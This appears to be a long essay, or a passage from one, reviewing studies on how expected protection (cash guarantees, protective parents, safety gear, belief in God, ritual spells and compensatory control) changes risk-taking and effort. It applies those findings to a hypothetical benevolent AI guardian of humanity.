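The economist Hans-Werner Sinn argued in *A Theory of the Welfare State* (1995) that redistribution insures people's careers and so encourages them to take more risks. In his model, the extra risks can be productive, but they can also be so large that more redistribution leaves incomes more unequal, even after tax.

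The same safety net can encourage bad businesses. If success would bring only $70,000, the business would earn $35,000 on average, less than the job pays. But with the guarantee, the man would receive either $70,000 or $20,000, an average of $45,000, so he might start it anyway. The extra risk-taking is useful only if enough of the new businesses are good.

A 2002 reform in France let unemployed people who started a business return to their unemployment benefits if it failed, and use them to top up a low income from it. *Can Unemployment Insurance Spur Entrepreneurial Activity?* (Hombert, Schoar, Sraer and Thesmar, 2020) found that people then created significantly more firms. The new firms were smaller at first, but they grew and survived about as well as firms from before the reform and were about as productive, so the safety net had not simply attracted people with worse ideas. Existing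 firms lost almost as many jobs as the new ones created, but the new jobs were more productive.

Recipients of the OpenResearch payments were more willing to take financial risks and more interested in starting a business, but the number who started one did not clearly increase. The effect seemed to grow over time, and the trial could not rule out a rise of up to 2.5 percentage points. The French reform protected people specifically against business failure, whereas the American payments were due to end after three years, perhaps before a new business could support its owner.

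### Lifelong guarantees, norms and children

A lifetime guarantee could reduce work much more than a three-year trial. Someone who knows that the payments will end has a reason to keep a job and maintain their skills. A trial also pays less in total. The $36,000 from OpenResearch comes to only $900 a year when spread over a 40-year career. The smaller total may matter less than it seems, because recipients appear to have spent nearly all the money as it arrived.

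In the Seattle and Denver experiment, husbands who had been promised payments for five years reduced their hours by 13% at the peak, about twice as much as those promised three years. Wives reduced theirs by 27% and single mothers by 32%. Burtless notes that people took several years to respond fully. However, a temporary negative income tax reduces the income people lose by taking time off for only a few years, so some may take more time off during those years than they would under a permanent scheme.

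Payments that last longer do not always reduce work. Baby's First Years, an American trial, paid low-income mothers $333 a month for about six years and found no effect on whether they had a job, though the monthly payments were only a third the size of OpenResearch's.

Attitudes to work might change if everyone received a guarantee. In the American and European trials, recipients lived mostly among people who still had to earn a living. Broockman and colleagues (2024) found some evidence that the OpenResearch recipients came to see work as more important, but three years may be too short for social norms to weaken. In Kenya, whole villages received payments, but workers from outside apparently took over the wage work that villagers gave up. If everyone in the world had a guarantee, there would be no workers without one to take over, although machines might do the work.

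Effects on children may take longer still to appear. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) found that parents who received the OpenResearch payments spent more on their children and supervised them more closely. These parents also reported more developmental problems and stress in their children, possibly because they were paying more attention. The children did not do substantially better at school.

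These children had no reason to expect the payments to support them as adults, but some Kenyan teenagers did. In the villages promised 12 years of payments, those aged 15 to 17 learned that they would receive their own payments when they turned 18. Their later choices about school and work could therefore show whether young people try less hard when they know they will have an income.

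## Overprotected and securely protected children

Parents are probably the closest thing in ordinary life to a known guardian. They are much stronger than their young children, they usually mean well, and the children know they are there. But parents protect in different ways. Suppose two girls are on a climbing frame. One girl's father sits on a bench, ready to run over if she falls, while the other girl's father holds her round the waist all the way up. Both girls are safe from serious harm and know it, but only the one whose father stays on the bench learns to climb.

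Studies of overprotection and studies of attachment seem to reach opposite conclusions about protection, partly because they measure different behaviour. Overprotection studies are about parents who step in when a child could manage alone, while attachment studies are mostly about parents who come when a child needs them.

### Help that children do not need

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Between Overparenting and Offspring’s Mental Health*, define overparenting as protection, control and involvement beyond what is normal for a child's age. For example, a parent may solve a problem before the child has tried, or keep the child from challenges they could handle. Combining 44 studies, mostly of young adults, they found that more overparenting was associated with more symptoms of anxiety (r = 0.16) and depression (r = 0.20).

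Here r is a correlation, which is 0 if two things are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly. If both measures follow a bell curve, an r of 0.20 means that about 56% of the more overparented half would have above-average symptoms of depression, compared with 44% of the other half. Overparented people were also very slightly more satisfied with their lives, perhaps because some took the extra attention as a sign of warmth.

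The link is a little stronger for a broader category called intrusive parenting, which also includes manipulating children through guilt. *Intrusive Parenting and Adolescent Internalizing and Externalizing Symptoms* (Ryan, Zimmer-Gembeck and colleagues, 2026) combined 231 studies of people aged 13 to 25 and found that intrusive parenting had a correlation of 0.24 with inward problems such as anxiety, and 0.22 with outward problems such as aggression. For overprotection alone, *Internalizing and externalizing correlates of parental overprotection* reports correlations of 0.14 to 0.18 with both kinds of problem.

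These findings fit passivity better than recklessness, since anxious people tend to avoid risks. McCoy, Dimler and Rodrigues (2024), in *Parenting in Overdrive*, combined 53 studies and found that young adults with overinvolved parents had less belief in their own ability to get things done (self-efficacy), were worse at regulating their behaviour and adjusted less well to their studies. The effects were small to moderate. The link with outward problems suggests some recklessness, but Ryan and colleagues found it weaker for delinquency than for aggression.

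Moral hazard may not be why overprotected children are passive. *A Systematic Review of “Helicopter Parenting” and Its Relationship With Anxiety* draws on self-determination theory, which holds that people need to make their own choices, feel competent and have caring relationships. A girl whose father holds her all the way up the climbing frame gets no chance to feel competent, whether or not she expects to be rescued. Hiding the helper would not solve the problem, because people would still have just as little to practise on. The same is true of Yudkowsky's man whose earnings made no difference to his total.

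### Anxious children attract protection

Most of this research cannot show that overprotection causes anxiety. In the meta-analysis by Hu and colleagues, 83% of the studies measured both at the same time, and parents may protect children more because the children are anxious.

Suppose 20 of 100 children are anxious, and parents give extra protection to half of the anxious children but only a quarter of the others. Thirty children then get extra protection, and ten of them, or a third, are anxious, compared with one in seven of the other 70. A survey would find a strong link between extra protection and anxiety even if the protection had harmed nobody.

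The way researchers collect data can also exaggerate the link. Ryan and colleagues found a larger correlation when they relied on the children's reports than when they used reports from several people. An unhappy teenager may describe both their mood and their parents more negatively.

Experiments on treatment provide better evidence. Families often change their behaviour to spare an anxious child distress, which psychologists call accommodation. A parent may sleep beside a child who fears separation, or stop inviting guests because a child fears meeting people. According to *A Pilot Trial of SPACE*, by Rozenblat, Shimshoni and colleagues, accommodation brings relief in the short term but is associated with worse symptoms later.

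Lebowitz, Marin and colleagues (2020), in *Parent-Based Treatment as Efficacious as Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Childhood Anxiety*, tested what happens when parents accommodate their children's anxiety less. They randomly divided 124 children with anxiety disorders, aged 7 to 14, into two groups. Sixty had cognitive behavioural therapy, the standard treatment, which teaches people to cope with their fears. For the other 64, therapists worked only with the parents.

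Both treatments took 12 weekly hour-long sessions, according to NIH's *Supportive parenting can reduce child's anxiety* (2019). The trained parents chose which accommodations to reduce, planned how to do it, and learned to tell their children they were confident the children could cope. Their children improved about as much as those who had therapy themselves. Newswise's *New treatment for childhood anxiety works by changing parent behavior* (2020) reports that about 60% of the children in each group no longer had any anxiety disorder.

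This is the best evidence that unneeded protection helps to keep children anxious, because the therapists changed only what the parents did. But the trial had no untreated group, so it cannot show how many children would have recovered anyway. The parents also learned to be more encouraging, which may have helped as much as protecting their children less. MDedge's *Parent-Led Digital CBT Effective for Childhood Anxiety* describes an online programme that taught parents to use standard therapy techniques with their children. It also worked about as well as standard therapy, so treating children through their parents may be effective even when reducing accommodation is not the main aim. DecenTrialz's *Parent-Based Treatment for Adolescent Anxiety* lists a more precise test planned by Yale University, which will compare the training with general education and support for the parents of 108 teenagers.

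Accommodation also fell in families where the child had therapy, although the trial did not train the parents. Those parents probably accommodated less because their children had become less anxious. If so, anxiety is a cause of protection as well as a result of it, and the correlations between the two overstate the harm protection does.

The trained parents openly stopped giving some kinds of help and explained why, without pretending to be unavailable. A known guardian could do the same.

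### Playing without an adult

Gray, Lancy and Bjorklund (2023), in *Decline in Independent Activity*, make a similar argument about whole societies. They believe that young people's mental disorders have risen primarily because adults have, over several decades, left them fewer chances to play, roam and do things alone. They argue that independent activity makes children happy at the time and prepares them to deal with stress later. In Florida Atlantic University's *All Work, No Independent Play Cause of Youth Declining Mental Health*, Bjorklund called the decline the result of "good intentions carried too far".

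Gray and colleagues' paper is a commentary on other people's research, and many other things changed over the same decades. They also blame pressure at school, which has little to do with protection. According to a summary by the Children & Nature Network, they conclude that the loss of independence is possibly a major cause but not the only one.

Studies of risky play test part of their argument more directly. Risky play is exciting play in which a child could get hurt, such as climbing trees, play-fighting or exploring without an adult. Brussoni, Gibbons and colleagues (2015), in *What is the Relationship between Risky Outdoor Play and Health in Children?*, reviewed 18 studies and linked risky play to more exercise and better social skills. Playing at heights was not related to how often or how badly children broke bones. They judged that the benefits outweighed the risks, but the evidence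 was moderate in quality at best.

Ramsden, Jerebine and colleagues (2026), in *Outdoor risky play and health-related outcomes in children aged 3–12 years*, reviewed 74 studies and again found mostly favourable results. But the measured effects were consistently small, and only five of the papers reported randomised trials. The best-supported finding is that children who can travel around without an adult get more exercise, but this is weak evidence about their state of mind.

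Only two of the studies measured how such freedom relates to mental health, with conflicting results. Children who could go further from home alone were less distressed, but those whose parents let them cross roads alone were less happy, apparently because they missed having company. In a randomised trial with 840 children aged six to nine, those whose playgrounds encouraged more adventurous play were happier at school after two years, though not after one. These findings give Gray and colleagues some support, but are far from showing that lost independence explains a rise in mental illness over decades.

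If protection stops children from learning to judge danger, it could make them reckless later. Teachers and parents often told researchers that risky play taught children to judge danger, but the measured evidence is less clear. In one study of 76 young children, a programme of risky play made them better at spotting risks in a computer test but did not measurably change how they handled risks in the playground. Only one study in the review by Ramsden and colleagues measured injuries statistically. It covered 862 children aged three to five and found that those who tried more kinds of risky play got hurt more often, although the difference was small among children with good self-control. No study has directly tested whether small injuries in childhood prevent serious ones later.

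Ramsden and colleagues distinguish risks, which a child can see and judge, such as a high branch, from hazards, which the child cannot recognise or manage, such as a rotten branch that looks sound. A parent who removes only the hazards leaves the child most of what they could learn from. Neyman's night watchman would do something similar for adults by guarding against catastrophes, which are too harmful to learn about from experience.

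### A protector in reserve

The psychiatrist John Bowlby and the psychologist Mary Ainsworth argued that reliable protection makes children more independent. In their theory of attachment, a parent who comes when needed is a secure base from which a child can explore. Ainsworth observed one-year-olds with their mothers in an unfamiliar room full of toys. Many explored while their mother was there, became upset and played less when she left, and went back to the toys after she returned and comforted them.

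A child who wanders further because a parent is watching is compensating for lower risk, as drivers with better brakes do. But the child learns by exploring, so the response is mostly welcome. *The relationship between attachment and mental health at work* applies the same idea to adults, who may find new tasks less threatening if they have an "available and responsive protector".

The psychologist Brooke Feeney tested this idea on couples in *The dependency paradox in close relationships* (2007). She predicted that people whose partners readily accept their dependence would become more self-sufficient, whereas they should become less so if help encourages people to rely on it. In two studies, she questioned couples, watched them interact in a laboratory, varied the help people received from their partner during a task they did alone, and tracked for six months how they pursued their own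 goals. People whose partners accepted their dependence when they needed help were more independent and self-sufficient.

The causation could partly run the other way, since it is easier to welcome requests from someone who rarely makes them. Laboratory experiments that vary the help reduce this problem, but they only test a short task. The finding applies to help that people need, and a partner who took over tasks that the other could do would be closer to an overprotective parent. Jakubiak, Fuentes and colleagues (2022), in *Social support is a balancing act*, found that people became less anxious about their relationships when partners supported both their dependence and their independence.

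Having help available can be better for people than receiving it. Kappes notes in *When goal sharing produces support that is not caring* that belonging to a social network helps people cope with stress, but that those who receive help often feel worse. This may be partly because people with bigger problems receive more help. But help with a task that reflects on someone's intelligence can also lower their opinion of themselves.

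This suggests a limited use for hidden help. Lewandowski (2025), in *Needy vs. Needed*, describes research in which quiet help, such as doing chores or managing details, lowered a partner's anxiety. The partners in such research know each other, and only particular acts of help go unnoticed. A guardian could announce that it exists and which disasters it will prevent, without pointing out every small favour. People would keep the reassurance of a secure base and might avoid some of the discouragement of receiving help.

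The way parents use their authority also matters. *Disentangling Autonomy-Supportive and Psychologically Controlling Parenting* (Bradshaw, Duineveld and colleagues, 2024) combined 238 studies with more than 126,000 participants. Autonomy support, in which parents consider the child's point of view, offer choices that suit the child's age and give reasons for rules, had a correlation of 0.30 with children's well-being. Psychological control, in which parents use guilt, threats or the withdrawal of love, had a correlation of 0.26 with problems such as anxiety and depression. Each link was somewhat smaller but remained after accounting for the other kind of parenting, and both held across regions and cultures.

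Firm but fair rules do not count as psychological control and can benefit children. Supporting autonomy also does not mean leaving children to fend for themselves, since a child can willingly rely on a parent. These studies are mostly about how parents exercise authority, not how much they protect. Parents may also find it easier to give choices to a happy child. Still, if giving reasons is part of what helps, people with a hidden guardian would miss that benefit, because it could not let them object or explain why it had stopped them.

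### Children in safety gear

Children respond to physical protection as risk compensation predicts. For *Understanding children's injury-risk behavior* (2006), Morrongiello, Walpole and a colleague filmed children aged 7 to 12 on an obstacle course. Each child ran the course once with safety gear and once without, in opposite directions to reduce the effect of practice. With the gear on, they ran faster and fell, tripped or bumped into things more often. Children who enjoyed thrills changed their behaviour most.

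Bulky gear might explain some of the stumbling, but it would not make children run faster. In another study, Morrongiello, Lasenby and Walpole described activities to children and asked how much risk they would take. In every situation, the children intended to take more risk with safety gear, whatever their age or sex. Some thought that the gear would prevent any injury or that it made them more skilful. These children misjudged the protection, but a child who expects the gear to prevent only serious injuries may be making a reasonable choice.

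ChiroFind's *Safety Gear No Substitute for Supervision* describes interviews by Morrongiello and Major in which parents said they would let their children take more risks with safety gear in all seven activities they were asked about, from cycling to trampolining. ChiroFind concludes that the extra risks leave children no safer than they would be without gear. For that to be true, the extra risks would have to offset 100% of the gear's protection. The interviews could not show this because they measured what parents would allow, not how often children got hurt.

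The two responses can add up, however. Suppose gear halves the chance of injury, so that 100 injuries a year should become 50. If children take 20% more risks, there are 60 injuries, which offsets 20% of the gear's benefit. If parents also let them do 20% more dangerous things, there are 72, and the offset rises to 44%. A known guardian could have the same double effect if governments relaxed safety rules and the people those rules protect became less careful. Studies of individuals alone would not measure the governments' response.

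### Children outgrow their parents

Hu and colleagues define overparenting relative to what is normal for a child's age, so feeding a healthy ten-year-old counts as overparenting, though feeding a baby does not. There are no such age norms for civilisations, so nobody can judge by comparison with others how much protection is too much for humanity.

Parents also prepare children to manage without them. *Mentalized Affectivity, Helicopter Parenting, and Psychopathological Risk in Emerging Adults* notes that young adults are expected to make their own decisions, support themselves and take on adult duties. A young man who cannot cook or handle a setback will suffer for it when his parents grow old and die, if not before. This argument against overprotection applies well to Goertzel's AI nanny, which would hand over control after 200 years, but less to a guardian that never left. Studies of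 automation show that adults can lose skills too.

But some of the apparent harm arises while the parents are still there. If overprotection makes children anxious and unsure of themselves, a permanent guardian that took over everything people could do for themselves might have the same effect.

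## Reminders of a protecting God

Many people already believe that a benevolent protector far stronger than any human watches over them. According to Nautilus' *Thinking About God May Encourage Risk-Taking*, about 97% of Americans whose God is the biblical one report having had his protection at least once. If knowing about a guardian makes people reckless or passive, some of these believers should already behave that way.

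The comparison is imperfect because believers have seen devout people fall ill and die, so they have less reason to count on rescue than people would under a guardian that saved nearly everyone. Still, some seem to rely on God's help enough to pay for it. In *God insures those who pay?*, Auriol, Lassébie and colleagues (2020) enrolled some church members in Ghana in funeral insurance and only told others about it. The insured members then gave significantly less money to their church. Apparently they had been giving partly to secure God's help in misfortune, though they also valued the help they could expect from their congregation.

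It is hard to learn whether belief in God's protection encourages risk-taking just by comparing religious people with everyone else. Religious people are less likely to use drugs or commit crimes, but that may be because their faith often forbids both. Nandi (2023), in *Activation of Religious Concepts in the Brain Lead to Greater Risk Taking*, cites a study in which more religious farmers in Ethiopia took greater farming risks, but they may also have differed from less religious farmers in wealth. Psychologists therefore usually take a mixed group of people, remind half of them of God, and see whether the two halves behave differently.

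### Subtle reminders

In *Taking a leap of faith*, Chan, Tong and Tan reported three experiments of this kind. In the first, which Nandi describes, 172 people saw the word "God", "Dad" or "Water" too briefly to notice it. They then pumped up a balloon on a screen, earning money with each pump but losing it if the balloon burst. People who had seen "God" pumped more.

Kupor, Laurin and Levav (2015), in *Anticipating divine protection?*, ran a larger set of experiments. In most of them, people unscrambled sentences, some of which contained words such as "divine", and then said how likely they were to take risks such as driving without a seat belt or starting a new career in their mid-thirties. People who had seen the religious words said they were more willing to take risks that didn't involve morality, and thought those risks were less dangerous. The effect was stronger among people who saw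 God as a reliable source of safety.

Kupor and colleagues also placed adverts on a social network, which showed them 452,051 times. Mentioning God led more people to click on adverts for risky but morally neutral activities, and fewer to click on adverts for immoral ones. In another experiment, people who had been thinking about God and then lost a gamble felt more negative towards God, as if they had expected help.

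All nine experiments gave statistically significant results, but The Psychologist's *Reminders of god don’t actually encourage us to take risks* (2020) points out that many only just did. Even if the effect is real and each experiment has an 80% chance of detecting it, all nine will succeed only 13% of the time. If each has a 60% chance, all nine will succeed 1% of the time. Unbroken runs of significant results are more common when researchers leave out failed experiments or try several ways of analysing the data.

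*Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* (Gervais and colleagues, 2020) repeated two of the experiments with 1,104 people, following a plan published in advance, and found no effect. The original and new data together favoured no effect by about 11 to 1, so someone who initially thought an effect and no effect equally likely should now be about 92% sure that these reminders do nothing. FORRT's *Anticipating Divine Protection?*, an entry in a database of replications, lists another failed replication, from a collection of student projects that Boyce and colleagues published in 2023.

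Gervais and colleagues did not repeat the advert experiment. It recorded what people did, but clicking on an advert for skydiving is very different from skydiving. The balloon experiment used an even subtler reminder than the sentences, so it is also weak evidence.

### Deliberate thought about God

Laurin, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, later worked with Cindel White and Chloe Dean on a more direct test. They asked 631 American Christians to describe a risk they had considered taking, then asked how willing they were to take it in the next three months. The group that had to think about God's influence over their lives before answering was slightly more willing. According to York University (2023), the researchers focused on morally neutral risks, such as climbing a mountain or moving somewhere new for a job.

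UBC MAGIC Lab's *God makes you risky?* describes the study as a registered report, meaning a journal reviewed the plan before the results were known. The journal therefore could not have chosen the study for its positive finding, which makes the study more convincing than the original nine experiments.

White thinks earlier studies gave inconsistent results because their reminders were too shallow. A scrambled sentence makes people bolder only if they notice the religious word, think of God, remember that God protects them, and apply this to a question about seat belts. Telling people to consider God's influence prompts most of these steps directly.

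If only one in ten people who unscramble a religious sentence think deliberately about God, the average effect on willingness to take risks would be a tenth of the effect of deliberate thought. An experiment would then need about 100 times as many people to detect it. The failed replications therefore show that scrambled sentences have little or no effect, but they provide much weaker evidence about people who consciously expect protection.

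Research on generosity shows a similar pattern. In *Implicit and explicit influences of religious cognition on Dictator Game transfers*, people decided how much money to share with someone else. Subtle religious reminders made no difference, while explicit ones may have made religious people slightly more generous.

A known guardian would be more like the open reminder than the word puzzle. A laboratory manager deciding whether to skip a containment check would probably remember, without being prompted, that the guardian might catch an escaped virus.

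Even so, people in White's study only said they were more willing to take a risk, and nobody checked whether they took it. The instruction also mentioned God's influence but not protection. A woman who thinks about God before moving to another city may feel that God wants her to go, even if she does not expect God to keep her safe there.

Participants' attempts to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted probably explain little of the effect. White asked them to guess the purpose of the study, and more than 90% of the guesses had nothing to do with God or religion.

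A bigger limitation is that both groups were Christian, so the study measured the effect of thinking about God at that moment, not of believing in God for years. If belief makes people bolder all the time, both groups would already have been bolder, and comparing them would not reveal it. York University notes that the results do not show whether religious people take more risks than others.

A little more boldness would not necessarily be bad. Stanford GSB (2015) reports that Laurin thinks it is impossible to say in general whether taking more risk is good or bad, because the best amount varies so much between situations. Someone who finally applies for a better job after thinking about God has taken a risk, but hardly a reckless one.

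### Frightening warnings

People who expect support may also pay less attention to warnings. In seven studies, Wu and Cutright (2018), *In god's hands*, found that fear-based adverts worked less well when people had God in mind. In one of these studies, described in Duke University's *Thoughts of God make fear-based advertising less effective* (2018), 217 people wrote about either their idea of God or their favourite season, then read adverts for flood insurance. Those who had written about God responded less to a frightening advert.

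Another study tested the reason. Each of its 602 participants read a quotation about God supporting people in hard times, one about God encouraging people to rely on themselves, or one that didn't mention religion. They then watched a frightening or neutral version of a commercial about plastic water bottles. The quotation about God's support weakened the response to fear, but people who had read about God encouraging self-reliance responded as strongly as those who had read nothing about God.

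This is closer to the argument about a guardian than most research on risk, because the researchers varied the promise of support itself. But the effect also appeared in atheists, though slightly weaker. Cutright suggests that atheists have absorbed the link between God and support from their culture. However, if people who expect no help from God respond in much the same way, the quotation may simply have been comforting, and the expectation of rescue may matter less than it seems.

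The studies also measured how people responded to adverts and did not track whether they were flooded without insurance. Cutright thought companies could probably sell the same products to religious customers with a different approach. If so, people who feel protected may still take precautions when someone gives them a reason other than fear. Public health agencies might then have to change how they present their advice, more than the advice itself, when people know they have a guardian.

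### Effort and temptation

Laurin had earlier studied effort with Aaron Kay and Gráinne Fitzsimons in six experiments with a total of 353 students (Medical Xpress, *Belief in god cuts two ways, study finds*, 2011). Reminders of God made the students work less hard towards their goals but helped them resist temptation.

*Can Belief in God Affect How We Act at the Office?* (Zimmerman, 2013) describes two of the experiments. In one, 37 engineering students made as many words as they could from six letters, after the researchers told them that the task predicted success in engineering. Students who had first unscrambled sentences with religious words found only two thirds as many words as the others. In the other, 23 students who wanted to eat healthily spent ten minutes alone with a bowl of 35 small cookies to taste and rate. Those who had read a speech about God ate fewer than three on average,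 while those who had read about Pluto ate nearly eight.

Laurin explains the two results by people's beliefs that God is all-powerful and sees everything. Working hard seems to have little point if God decides what happens, and people who think God is watching behave as they do when another person is watching. A guardian with worldwide surveillance might also make people work less toward their goals and resist temptation more.

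But these experiments are weak evidence for either effect. Studies with about a dozen people in each group usually detect only very large effects, so they tend to exaggerate any effect they find. The word puzzle experiment also used the kind of reminder that later failed to influence risk-taking in much larger samples. And finding words in six letters is not much like pursuing a career, even though the researchers told the students the two were related.

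Later work suggests that belief in a powerful God can also increase effort. Khenfer and colleagues (2017), in *When God's (not) needed*, made some people doubt their ability to get what they wanted. These people were more committed to their goals after a reminder of a God who controls events, but not after a reminder of a God who created the world. The researchers argue that belief in a controlling God reassures people that actions have reliable consequences, which matters most to people who doubt their own ability.

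Landau, Khenfer and colleagues (2018), in *When and Why Does Belief In a Controlling God Strengthen Goal Commitment?*, tested whether it matters how people think God acts. People became more committed to saving money, doing well in their studies and improving their health when they saw God's interventions as following a logic they could understand, but not when they thought that God worked in mysterious ways.

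To see why this might be so, suppose one student believes that God helps people who study, so that studying raises her chance of passing an exam from 40% to 80%. Another believes that God decides for unknowable reasons, and that she has a 60% chance of passing whether she studies or not. Both expect God to control the result, and their average chances are the same, but only the first has a reason to study.

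Yudkowsky's two AIs differed in much the same way, since only the one that gave a flat grant left the man a reward for working. If Landau and colleagues are right, a guardian that was unpredictable about when it would help, as some central banks have been about rescues, might discourage effort as well as recklessness. A guardian with clear rules could make people less passive even if they were more aware of it.

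Landau and colleagues also combined results in a meta-analysis and found a reliable effect. But a meta-analysis in the same paper, by the original researchers, is a weaker check than a new experiment by other researchers. Given what happened to the studies of risk, the finding about predictable help is best treated as promising.

A much larger experiment in the Philippines is more reassuring about effort. Bryan, Choi and Karlan (2018), in *Randomizing Religion*, studied 6,276 very poor households and randomly assigned some of them to 15 weekly half-hour sessions on Protestant theology and values. Six months after the sessions ended, people in the assigned households were more religious and had higher incomes, but the amount they worked had not changed significantly. An exploratory analysis suggested that they had become more persistent.

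The programme taught values as well as theology, so lessons about how to live could have hidden some passivity caused by trust in God. Many of the families were probably Christian already, so the sessions would have strengthened or redirected a belief in a protecting God more often than they created one. Bryan and colleagues also report that the programme's effect on religiosity had faded after 30 months. But the trial measured people's work and income over months and found no sign that stronger faith made them idle.

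### Protection against thieves

In the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, many people buy protection from their ancestors. A traditional practitioner performs a ritual that puts the ancestors' power into an object, and the owner has to follow certain rules to keep the power working. *On the Importance of African Traditional Religion for Economic Behavior* (Butinda, Lameke and colleagues, 2023) used these rituals to test what happens when shopkeepers believe their stock is protected.

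In one study, 44 village beer sellers recorded their business every day on a smartphone. They were too afraid of theft. On 8.9% of days they expected to be robbed the next day, but they were robbed on only 1.9% of days. They kept little beer in the shop so there would be less to steal, and about once a week they ran out of something, losing about $23 in sales each time.

In the summer of 2017 the researchers paid for every seller to have an anti-theft ritual, in random order, so that they could compare protected sellers with those still waiting. Thirty of the sellers had used a protective object in the previous 75 days, and the researchers counted them as believers. After the ritual, the believers' expectations of theft roughly halved. They bought more beer, ran out less often and made more profit, although thefts were as common as before. The other 14 sellers went through the same journey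 and ceremony, but their business did not change.

The sample is small, and the researchers could not assign belief at random. But the sellers risked their own money, so this study provides better evidence that trust in a protector changes behaviour than the laboratory studies do. The sellers left more beer where thieves could take it, much as risk compensation predicts.

The extra risk helped the sellers in this case because they had been too cautious before. A seller who already judged the danger correctly would have bought too much beer after the ritual and lost money on average. Whether a guardian's promise makes people reckless will likewise depend on how frightened they were before they heard it.

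### Protection against bullets

Fighters in the same region use spells that are supposed to stop bullets. *Why Being Wrong Can Be Right* (Nunn and Sanchez de la Sierra, 2017) describes the village of Bulambika, which a Hutu militia regularly raided. In 2012 the militia killed 13 people in one neighbouring village and 32 in another. That year an elder dreamed that his ancestors had taught him to make young men bulletproof with a powder. He gave the powder to a goat, other villagers shot at the goat, and it survived.

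Until then, villagers had fled from raids. Now the young men went through the ritual and stayed to fight, at first with only machetes. Some died, but their friends concluded that the dead men had broken one of the spell's rules. The survivors took guns from the militiamen they killed and eventually drove the militia out. When the researchers arrived in March 2015, the village had been at peace for two years.

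The protection was imaginary, so the young men were in more danger than they knew. Nunn and Sanchez de la Sierra argue that the belief was still good for the village, because defence depends on everyone's courage, but each man who fights bears the risk himself. Without such a belief, people fight less than would be best for all of them.

Their model has two defenders, who each choose an effort between 0 and 1. Both enjoy the resulting safety, which is the square root of their two efforts multiplied together. Each man also bears a cost of half his own effort squared. A man who believes in the spell acts as if this cost were lower than it is. The first two rows below come from the model, and the third follows from its equations:

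| Who believes that fighting costs half as much as it does | Effort | What each man gets, after the true cost |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 each | 0.375 each |
| Both | 1 each | 0.5 each |
| Only one | Believer 0.84, sceptic 0.59 | Believer 0.35, sceptic 0.53 |

If both men believe, both are better off, even though each misjudges his own danger. If only one believes, he is worse off than if neither did, and the sceptic next to him gains most. The belief can also be too strong. If effort could rise above 1 and both men thought fighting cost only a quarter of what it does, each would choose an effort of 2 and end up with nothing.

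Bulambika is a single case, and there is no similar village that lacked the spell to compare it with. After two massacres nearby, the young men might have fought even without the spell. The beliefs are common, though, since 46 of the 53 armed groups on which the researchers had information used spells. The story still shows how boldness can be useful when others share the benefit. For example, more volunteers might enter an epidemic zone if a guardian really protected them. Without one, each has to weigh personal danger against a benefit that goes mostly to strangers.

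The rules attached to the spells also affected behaviour. Some were arbitrary, such as a ban on drinking rainwater, and made deaths easy to explain without doubting the spell. Others forbade fighters to steal from civilians, rape them or kill them. A man who thought a theft would let the next bullet through had a strong reason not to steal, even when no commander could see him. Many of the militias began with strict rules of this kind but relaxed them as their ties to the local population weakened.

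## Loss of personal control and trust in powerful protectors

The young men of Bulambika put their faith in a spell after massacres in two neighbouring villages had shown how little they could do to protect themselves. Compensatory control theory, developed by the psychologist Aaron Kay and others, may explain why powerless people look for a powerful protector. *Who needs control?* (Gibbs, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes three stages. First, someone feels unable to control events, which threatens their belief that the world is orderly. They then restore this belief, for example by trusting that God or the government is in control. Finally, because the world seems orderly again, they feel able to influence their own lives and return to their goals.

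In-Mind's *Sense-making through science* explains the theory with a glass that people want to keep full. Their own control over events fills part of it, and control by outside powers fills the rest. If one part shrinks, people top up the other.

A known guardian could upset this balance. Suppose a health minister learns that a guardian will stop every pandemic. Her own work now seems to matter less, so she feels less in control. According to the theory, she should then trust the guardian more. If she also leaves more of her work to it, she will feel even less in control, and her trust should rise again. She could become passive this way without ever deciding to take advantage of the guardian. Tegmark's "Protector God", which hides to preserve people's feeling of control, would avoid the problem.

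### Belief in God and support for government

Kay and four colleagues reported the first experiments in *God and the Government* (2008). In one, people described a pleasant recent event over which they had either total control or none. They then rated how plausible it was that God, or some other nonhuman entity, controls what happens in the world. Those who recalled having no control found this more plausible. The task did not affect belief in God as the world's creator, which fits the theory because a creator need not control events now.

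The theory makes the same prediction about governments. Across 67 countries, people who felt less control over their lives wanted the government to take more responsibility. Patheos' *Out of control* (2009) reports that this pattern disappeared in countries with corrupt governments. In another experiment, thinking about a lack of control made people more resistant to change, but only if they trusted the government. People may therefore turn to a protector only if they already think it is on their side.

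People may also substitute one protector for another. Scientific American's *In God We Trust* describes the four studies in *For God (or) country* (2010). Canadian students who read that their government was close to collapse believed more strongly in a controlling God than students who read that it was doing well. In another study, people who read that God could not intervene in the world, even if he existed, rated their political system more favourably. If these results are right, trust in a known guardian might partly replace people's trust in God and governments as well as their confidence in themselves.

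### What happened when researchers repeated the work

The first experiment on belief in God had only about nine people in each group. Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2019), in *Compensatory control and religious beliefs*, calculated that a study this small would have a 12 to 17% chance of detecting an effect of the size that later research suggested.

Hoogeveen's team, which included Kay, repeated the experiment with 438 Dutch and 391 American participants, following a plan published in advance. Belief in a controlling God, on a scale from 1 to 7, barely differed between the groups:

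| | Recalled having total control | Recalled having no control |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2.76 | 2.55 |
| United States | 3.20 | 3.37 |

When the analysis accounted for how religious people were, the data favoured no effect by about 5 to 1 in the Netherlands and 11 to 1 in the United States.

The memory task also failed to make people feel less in control of their lives. They did recall events they had not controlled, but one of these was a neighbour quietly paying for dinner, which is unlikely to make anyone feel powerless. The replication therefore casts serious doubt on the original result, which came from the same task, but it is a weaker test of the theory. Belief in God did not rise, which is evidence against the possible explanation that people's sense of control fell but trusting God restored it before the researchers measured it.

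The Americans who felt less in control of their lives believed somewhat more in a controlling God, but the Dutch showed no such pattern. The American link was small, and the causation could run the other way, since someone who thinks God decides everything has a reason to feel less in control.

The experiments on government have had less scrutiny. The entry *God and the government* in FORRT's replication database lists only the study by Hoogeveen and colleagues, which did not test support for government.

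Kay and others have also claimed more broadly that people who lack control look for structure of any kind, such as simple explanations and clear patterns. *Compensatory control and the appeal of a structured world* (2015) combined 55 studies and found a correlation of 0.25 between reduced control and seeking structure. Van Elk and Lodder later found that this analysis had overstated the studies' margins of error, which hid signs that failed studies had gone unpublished. Their correction lowered the correlation to about 0.19. If that is right, about 65% of people in a low-control group would seek structure more than the average person in the comparison group. However, someone can prefer simple explanations without trusting a protector.

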